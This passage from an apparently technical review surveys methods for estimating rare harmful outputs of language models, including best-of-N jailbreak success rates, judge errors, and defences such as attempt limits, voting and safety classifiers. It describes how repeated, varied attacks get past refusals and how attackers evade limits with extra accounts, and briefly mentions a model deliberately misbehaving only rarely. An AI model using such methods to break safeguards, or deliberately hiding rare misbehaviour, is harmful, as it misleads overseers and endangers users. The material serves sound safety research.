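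The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If one unusual request activated all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as one in 100. A useful method must therefore identify how the features depend on each other, even for inputs that never appeared in testing.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the general problem as estimating

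$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $C$ returns 1 if the output has the property of interest. The experiments, by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They estimated how often random strings of tokens would make a very small model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

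One group of methods uses importance sampling and searches for inputs that make the target token more likely. A second group uses activations from ordinary inputs to predict what the model would do on unusual ones. The best method in the second group splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 60,000 real activations, this produces 3.6 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would lead to the target token. It assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

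Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling. The Alignment Research Center still prefers to work on activations because importance sampling can't help when harmful inputs are too hard to find. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can practically find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate, at about $2^{-256}$, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

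*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated this comparison with a new method that divides the event into stages and searches among activations instead of inputs. Input searches often failed to find the rarest events and returned estimates of zero. The new method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that recombines activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer overestimates.

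The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes the goal as a calculation based on a network's structure that always does at least as well as random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for one case, simple untrained networks with random weights. A trained language model is much harder to analyse because training gives its weights a complicated structure.

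### Training a model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split the training tasks at random into a small set and a large one. They then use the small set and the line from Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest risks in the large set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

A model could satisfy this goal by becoming predictably dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest failure probability on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a task's risk.

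They tested it on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instructed to keep a password secret. Every prompt tried to extract the password, but about 0.3% were especially strong attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training reduced it by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training greatly reduced the highest probability of revealing the password.

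In the second experiment, a simple agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and each grid layout had a single risk score. Only about 0.15% of layouts had many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

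The method helped less on real prompts. On the toxic user prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password experiment covered only the reply's first token, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

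### From single answers to long runs

Most of this evidence comes from outputs much shorter than an agent's run:

| Method | What researchers tested | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Fixed sentences, short answers and multiple-choice questions | Token probabilities, or many samples per query |
| Angell and colleagues | Single answers without written reasoning | The model's weights |
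| Yang and colleagues | Outputs of up to 50 tokens | The model's weights |
| Alignment Research Center | One token from models with up to four layers | The model's activations |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The first token of a reply, and complete runs on a small grid | The ability to retrain the model |

The rule of three applies unchanged to complete runs, because it needs only a count and a reliable judge. But while three million clean runs might be affordable for short answers, they would be too expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task.

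Forecasting also works in principle with tasks in place of queries. But no single sentence represents a harmful run, so the developer must measure each task's harm probability by running the agent many times. Testing 1,000 tasks with 500 runs each takes 500,000 runs. Any task without a harmful run has a measured probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the developer needs at least ten tasks on which harm occurred. The grid experiment avoided this problem because its score also measured how close the agent came to failing. Developers would need a similar measure for real agents.

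Importance sampling becomes less stable as runs get longer, because each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each ratio is either 1.05 or 1/1.05, with equal chances. After 50 tokens, weights typically vary by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. After 10,000 tokens, they vary by a factor of about 130, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. The formula requires a realistic simulation of the user, and for an agent, the tools would have to be simulated too. Altering the model for only a few important decisions would keep the weights more stable, provided the developer knew which decisions mattered.

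*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability that a model breaks a safety rule in one turn of a conversation, in a population of users that includes attackers. Its accuracy figures come from a much simpler problem, recognizing handwritten digits, where the true values were available. Developers also can't calculate the probability for a whole run from the probability per turn unless they know how the risk changes from one turn to the next.

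A model that deliberately misbehaved only on very rare occasions would strain all of these methods.

For long runs, dividing the event into stages may be the most practical approach, because developers can already save an agent's context and restart it from there. The probability of harm is the probability that a run reaches a dangerous situation multiplied by the probability that it then ends in harm. In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the second probability was about 69%. If one run in 10,000 reached such a situation, the chance of an intrusion by this route would be about one in 14,500 per run. The developer could measure the first probability from records of ordinary use, without waiting for harm to occur. The estimate would leave out dangerous situations that nobody had thought to look for.

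## Attackers who repeat their attempts

A small probability of harm matters more when somebody is trying to cause harm, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with dangerous instructions 1% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting the instructions at least once, and loses almost nothing from the refusals. A company whose agent serves 100 customers, with a 1% chance of harm each time, can't discard the bad runs. It needs all 100 to be safe, and the chance of that is only 37%.

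Attackers also choose the request and its wording, and they can keep reusing whatever works best, so forecasts based on ordinary test queries don't apply to them.

### Best-of-N attacks

In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends a harmful request up to $N$ times, usually with slight changes each time, and stops at the first harmful answer. (Developers use the same name for drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score.) *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. When the experimenters sent each request once, unchanged, the figure was 0.6%. Much newer models have replaced those tested, but later research on repeated attempts builds on this experiment.

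The attack draws on two kinds of randomness, since each attempt uses a new version of the prompt and a newly sampled answer. Varying the prompt mattered more. With 500 attempts per request, it succeeded at least once on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording, depending on the model. Sampling also contributed. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts at a temperature of 1, only 15% to 46% of the new answers were harmful, depending on the model.

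### Success rates when requests differ

The attack success rate at $N$ attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of requests that an attacker breaks within $N$ attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $\theta$, the request survives all $N$ with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Requests differ in how vulnerable they are, so the success rate for a whole collection is an average over their values of $\theta$:

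$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right]$$

It would be wrong to put the average $\theta$ into the formula for a single request. Suppose a quarter of the requests have a success probability of 0.1 per attempt, a quarter have 0.01, a quarter 0.001 and a quarter 0.0001. The average is about 2.8%. The table compares this mixture with a collection in which every request has that average probability:

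| Attempts per request | Mixed requests | Identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 100% |

In the mixed collection, the attacker soon breaks the easy requests, and the remaining ones are increasingly hard. The share of requests broken grows more slowly, but for much longer. A test with 100 attempts per request would miss more than half of the requests that an attacker with 10,000 attempts could break.

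### The Beta model

To predict ASR@N for a large $N$, a developer needs to know how $\theta$ varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, where the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape.

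Multiplying this density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the second exponent by $N$, so the average has an exact solution:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For large $N$, the share of requests still unbroken therefore falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

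The power law comes from the hardest requests. After $N$ attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with a success probability below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a probability below a small value $t$ is proportional to $t^\alpha$, so the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are almost impossible to break, so the success rate rises slowly. Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small $\alpha$ as a sign of rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.

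The developer makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of the forecast then starts from the measured success rate at $n$ attempts:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The unbroken share is 0.6, and $(100/1{,}000)^{0.3}$ is about 0.50. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.50$, or about 70%. Each further tenfold increase halves the unbroken share, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts is about 85%.

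Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts of ASR@1000 based on 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it counts every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

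The average error makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. In six of the twelve combinations, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too low. The largest error was 6 points. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the true success rates may have been rising faster than the power law predicts.

The growth rate can also change which attack looks more dangerous, so a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the best-of-N attack from 2024 did worse than a rival, ADV-LLM, after one attempt but better by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, best-of-N had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to one of the judges.

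### The barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the success rate follows no fixed power law. The paper borrows a picture from physics in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing barriers. At temperature $T$, one answer to one version of a request is harmful with probability

$$p = e^{-A-B/T}$$

or with probability 1 if the formula gives more than that. The barrier $A$ belongs to the request and stays the same for every version. The barrier $B$ depends on the version, so each new version brings a new random draw of $B$. Five numbers describe a given model under a given attack: the average and spread of $A$ across requests, the average and spread of a second quantity that controls how large $B$ tends to be, and the correlation between the two.

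The model separates new prompts from new completions (fresh answers to the same prompt). If an attacker tries $N$ versions of a request and draws $M$ completions for each, the success rate is

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{requests}}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{versions}}\left[(1-p)^M\right]\right)^N\right]$$

Suppose that half the versions of a request produce a harmful answer 20% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who tries ten versions once each succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. An attacker who tries a single version ten times succeeds with probability $0.5 \times (1-0.8^{10})$, or 45%, because half the time that version never works. This is consistent with the advantage of new versions that Hughes and colleagues found.

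Temperature affects only $B$. If $p$ is 0.01 at a temperature of 1 and $A$ is 2, $p$ rises to 0.037 at a temperature of 2. If temperature affected both barriers, $p$ would rise to 0.1. Biroli fitted the model at a temperature of 1 and used it to predict the results at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Its prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a rule in which temperature affects both barriers.

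However, the formula can't hold down to a temperature of zero. It predicts that the success rate approaches zero as $T$ does, because $B/T$ grows without limit. But in the 2024 experiments, best-of-N attacks at temperature zero still worked on every model, and for Claude 3 Opus the success rate fell by only 0.7%.

The dispute over the power law concerns the hardest requests. In the barrier model, the logarithm of a request's success probability follows roughly a bell curve, which leaves fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent, meaning the rate at which the unbroken share falls, then keeps rising as the attacker continues. Biroli measured it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 requests, using two automatic judges:

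| Attempts | Exponent, Granite judge | Exponent, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

If the exponent rises with more attempts, the attacker succeeds on more requests than under a power law with a constant exponent. In the example with 40% success at 100 attempts, suppose the exponent rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 by the thousandth attempt. The attacker would succeed on about 79% of the requests, compared with 70% if the exponent stayed at 0.3.

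Biroli also fitted both models to data with up to 100 versions per request and used them to predict the unbroken share for up to 10,000. With the Granite judge, the barrier model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model by 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for another. The barrier model was also more accurate with the stricter HarmBench judge and when both judges had to agree. Its extra parameters probably don't explain its greater accuracy, because with one completion per version its predictions depend almost entirely on two numbers, the average and spread of the combined barrier.

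### Data that could decide between the models

The two models often give similar forecasts over short ranges. For the smaller Qwen model, their forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. An experiment to distinguish the two would have to continue well beyond that and check whether the exponent levels off, as the Beta model requires, or keeps rising.

It would also need a large collection of requests. In any finite collection, one request is the hardest to break, and after enough attempts it accounts for nearly all of the share that remains unbroken. That share then falls exponentially, as it does for any single request, whichever model is correct. Biroli argues that this effect could explain an exponential speed-up that other researchers reported.

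Each request should receive the full number of attempts, even after the first success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the experimenters behind the 2024 best-of-N data stopped working on a request after a success or after 10,000 attempts, and suggests that this may have distorted the exponents estimated from those data. A request that first succeeds on attempt 50 might have a success probability of 0.5% or 10% per attempt, and more attempts would show which is closer.

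Finally, the labels must be reliable for the hardest requests. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 300, no request can appear to have a success probability below about 0.3%. Nearly unbreakable requests then look easier to break than they are, and the judge's errors alone raise the exponent. Such errors can't easily explain all of Biroli's results, since the barrier model also predicted better when two judges had to agree. The experiments covered open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks required access to the model's internals, so the same comparison on leading commercial models could give a different result.

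### Judges' mistakes under repetition

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and drew 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with detailed grading instructions gave 50%. One of the researchers also read through the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

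Some answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent text containing words from the request, but the repeated attempts also uncovered real failures. In the main experiment, where the model answered each of these requests only once, all three methods gave a success rate of zero.

Repetition also magnifies a judge's false alarms. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that independently flags 1% of harmless answers would wrongly count about 39% of requests as broken after 50 answers to each.

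An apparent success after thousands of attempts is more likely to be a false alarm than an early one, because it has usually come on a hard request, where real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If a request has a true success probability of 10%, about 99% of the flagged answers are harmful. If the probability is one in 10,000, the judge raises about ten false alarms for each real success, so only about one flag in 11 is correct.

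Biroli checked this by labelling 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model by hand, and estimated that only 14% of the answers flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. For the 20 hardest requests, the audit covered 97 answers that only Granite had flagged, and just two were harmful.

The judges also missed harmful answers. Biroli labelled 96 of the answers that both judges had judged harmless and found three harmful ones. If that rate held for all 3.8 million such answers, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful answers, while at least one of them caught about 29,000. The sample is small, so the true number missed could be a third of that estimate or nearly three times it. Relying on a judge can therefore make the count of requests on which an attacker succeeded too high, even when the count of harmful answers is too low.

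Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand, so false alarms did not inflate their final figures. False alarms may have lowered the figures slightly, because the attack stopped once the judge flagged an answer. If a reviewer then rejected that answer, the attack could count as a failure even though further attempts might have worked.

A real success can also be of little use to the attacker. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded successful answers by whether they contained specific, usable detail. Within 100 attempts, one attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests on a defended Llama model, 22 on a Qwen model and 15 on a Gemma model. When only answers with usable detail were counted, those figures fell to 24, 8 and 1.

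Judges that are language models can also change their verdict on the same answer, as happened in Larsen's tests of refusals. In tests by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when ten verdicts in a row had to be "harmful" instead of one. The fall disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero. That setting makes a judge consistent but does not make it accurate, and Monteuuis and colleagues cite *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) as evidence that such judges do only slightly better than chance on attacked models.

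Requiring every verdict to agree is a sensible way to remove doubtful successes. But requiring a prompt to succeed on every attempt would measure its reliability and exclude prompts that work one time in ten, which are still enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

### Attempt limits

The simplest defence is to limit how many times somebody can try. The value of a limit depends on how quickly success grows. The following table uses a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 22.6$, which matches the earlier example at 100 attempts:

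| Limit on attempts per request | Share of requests broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 68% |

Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 10 would prevent most of the successes here. A developer can also reverse the forecast to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate:

$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\tau$ is the target. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict when the success rate would reach 95% in three combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

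Limits on attempts do little against an attack that usually works within one or two attempts. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded on about half of its individual attempts against undefended models, so even a limit of two would leave most requests exposed. An attacker can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. With 100 accounts and ten attempts on each, the attacker is back to 1,000 attempts. If a model's weights are public, the attacker can run a private copy without any limit.

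These figures all come from attacks on systems that didn't limit repeated attempts, so they show what a limit could achieve only if attackers can't evade it. Honest users also repeat requests when an answer is poor or a connection fails. Counting only refused requests would spare most of them from the limit, but an attacker's attempt wouldn't count if the model gave a harmless reply that wasn't a refusal.

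### Detecting repeated requests

Repetition also gives the defender more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being shut out is at most about 17%, however many attempts they plan. False alarms also accumulate. If one ordinary request in 1,000 triggers the alarm, an honest user has a 63% chance of losing their account within 1,000 requests.

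The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of detection. If the detector can't recognise a particular style of attack at all, repeated attempts in that style won't make detection more likely.

Software can easily spot exact repeats, but blocking them stops only the weaker form of the attack, in which the attacker draws new answers to the same prompt. Recognising varied versions of the same request is harder. Zhang and colleagues standardised the text of each prompt before a safety check, hoping to turn an attacker's variations into a single form. For a typical request, 100 variations still produced 100 different texts, so a detector that compared the standardised texts would have found no repeats.

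A detector could compare the meaning of requests instead of their wording. This would catch more variations, but it would also flag people who rephrase a legitimate question after a refusal. It could also flag security researchers, who may ask many similar questions in a day's work.

### Voting over randomised copies

Another defence makes the system's response depend less on the exact wording of a prompt. The software creates several randomly altered or reworded copies of the prompt, the model answers each one, and the system follows the majority. If an attack works only with particular wording, the model should refuse most of the copies.

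Suppose each of five copies independently leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.1. The probability that three or more do is 0.0086, so the vote makes a single attempt about 12 times less likely to succeed. But an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 58% chance of success. If the probability for each copy is 0.01, voting lowers the attacker's chance over 100 attempts from 63% to 0.1%. The defence can therefore work very well on requests that are already hard to break, but it helps much less on requests that are easier to break.

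Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, a published defence that takes a vote over five paraphrased copies of the prompt. On the Llama and Qwen models, it lowered the success rate of individual attempts from roughly 50% to 33%, but the share of requests broken within 100 attempts fell by only two percentage points on Llama and four on Qwen. On the Gemma model, that share fell from 97% to 54%.

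The experiment gave the defence an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The defence's internal judge received the original harmful request in plain words, while a real system would receive only the attacker's version. The weak results on Llama and Qwen are therefore probably not due to the test being unfair to the defence.

### Safety checks that attackers can resample

Some defences use a language model to judge whether a request is harmful. If the model samples its verdict, an attacker who tries again gets a new verdict as well as a new answer. The defence SAGE has this weakness because it prompts the model under attack to assess the request and respond to it in a single output. SelfDefend assesses the request with a separate model running at temperature zero.

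Zhang and colleagues repeated one fixed prompt 100 times for each of 100 requests. They did this with the attacked model at a temperature of 1 and again at zero. The figures are the numbers of requests broken at each temperature:

| Model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96, then 83 | 59, then 16 | 21, then 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97, then 74 | 12, then 0 | 21, then 17 |
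| Qwen2.5-7B | 98, then 86 | 17, then 1 | 20, then 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95, then 81 | 25, then 14 | 18, then 15 |

Removing the randomness helped SAGE far more than it helped the undefended models. It made less difference for SelfDefend, whose verdict was already fixed. On the largest model, the gap between the two defences could be due to chance.

A defence that stops more individual attempts can still fail on more requests when attackers repeat their attempts. On the Gemma model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, and LlamaGuard-3, a standard safety classifier, stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts per request, the attacker had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The classifier's failures were concentrated on fewer requests because it always gives the same result for the same prompt.

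A fixed verdict is much less useful when the attacker changes the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, repeating a fixed prompt against the classifier succeeded on 13 requests, while varying the prompt succeeded on 57. Against SAGE, fixed prompts succeeded on 67 and varied prompts on 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest using both defences together, since the classifier blocks most of the fixed prompts that defeat SAGE. They did not test the combination against varied prompts, which often defeated each defence separately, or measure how many harmless requests it would refuse.

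## Majority voting over repeated samples

Even when nobody is attacking a model, a vote over several of its answers can correct its random mistakes. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but voting makes the result worse when a wrong answer is more common.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard form of the method. It has three steps:

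1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample several of these reasoning paths instead of decoding one greedily.
3. Extract the final answer from each path and return the most common one.

Suppose ten samples on an arithmetic question give the answer 18 four times, 26 twice, and four other numbers once each. Majority voting returns 18, because an answer wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the best-known early result, in which the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question.

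The right answer can win the vote even if most samples are wrong, because it only needs more votes than any other single answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. In a vote over 100 samples, the right answer wins more than 99% of the time. If the model instead gives one wrong answer with probability 0.7, the right answer almost never wins. A single sample is right 30% of the time in both cases, so single-sample accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of the vote. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) includes a proof that merging different wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win.

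Voting over more samples doesn't always improve accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this pattern. Suppose each question has only one possible wrong answer, and the model samples the right answer with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest. One sample per question gives an accuracy of 67.5%, and a majority vote over five gives 69.9%. With 101 samples, the vote is right on nearly all the easy questions but only 16% of the hard ones, and accuracy falls to about 58%.

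### Results with newer models

Voting adds little when a model already answers nearly every question correctly. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 98% to 99.6%, but it used about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Flash-Lite used about 20 times as many tokens to gain 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which amounts to one more correct answer out of the 250 questions tested.

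Much of the sampling is avoidable. Loo cites a method by Aggarwal and colleagues that stops sampling once the answers have converged. It cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

Reasoning before answering both hurts and helps majority voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which makes it easier for a wrong answer to outvote the right one. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

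Across eight models on MATH-500, majority voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that didn't. In both groups, it removed about a quarter of the errors found in single samples. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably improve on a plain count in any of 280 comparisons.

Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but voting can't supply an answer that no sample contains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the samples could have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes.

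Drawing eight more answers from the same model rarely changed the majority answer. Having the model write eight programs and running them helped more. Ma and Zhang corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none by replacing the majority answer only when at least six of the eight programs agreed on a different one.

Voting can also raise average accuracy slightly while making a right answer less likely on many questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without reasoning training on 198 graduate-level science questions, with votes over 64 samples. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Qwen's largest drop on a single question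 was 47 percentage points.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is much more valuable in a long task where each step is easy but a single mistake makes the whole task fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAKER, a system for such tasks, and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A single model that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

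MAKER divides the task into the smallest possible subtasks, so each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. No call receives the full history, so a long record can't degrade the model's answers.

For every move, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If $k = 3$ and the first three answers match, sampling stops there. If one of the three differs, the leader is ahead two to one and needs the next two votes to win four to one. It takes more samples if other answers come up in between.

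The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula when it has only one rival. Let the right answer have probability $p$ and the wrong one $1-p$. For every series of votes that the right answer wins, swapping the two answers gives a series that the wrong one wins. The winner always finishes exactly $k$ votes ahead, so the first series is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. These are the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability is therefore

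$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Voting raises the odds to the power $k$, just as lowering the temperature from 1 to $1/k$ does for a choice between two tokens. But voting applies to a whole answer of any length.

If each sample is right 99% of the time, the results for a million steps are:

| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of no error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
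|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The subtasks must be small for this to work. If one call produced $m$ moves, two answers would match only if all $m$ moves were the same. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole task as

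$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where $s$ is the number of steps and $c$ is the cost of generating one step. With $p=0.99$ and the same required lead, 100 moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much as one move per call. With 1,000 moves per call, the task would cost about 23,000 times as much.

MAKER also discards any response that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, and samples a new one. In the experiment, about one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The main benefit of discarding suspect responses was to reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If a share $v$ of responses passes these checks, MAKER needs $1/v$ times as many samples on average.

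For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, because its price and accuracy made it the cheapest proprietary option for the whole task. They had first tested it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong in both tests. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, with a required lead of three votes and a temperature of zero for the first vote and 0.1 for the rest. It settled most moves after three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

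The run shows models reliably carrying out a known plan. The prompt supplied the strategy, every step had one correct answer, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the models themselves vote on how to split up a problem, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### When a wrong answer is more likely

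The same formula shows that requiring a larger lead makes the more probable answer win more often, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single rival has 0.6. With a required lead of three, the odds of the right answer winning are $(0.4/0.6)^3 \approx 0.30$, which is a probability of about 23%. With a required lead of ten, the probability is less than 2%.

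To win the vote, the right answer must be more likely than each wrong answer, but its probability doesn't need to exceed half. If the right answer had a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers had 0.1 each, sampling until one answer led by three votes would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

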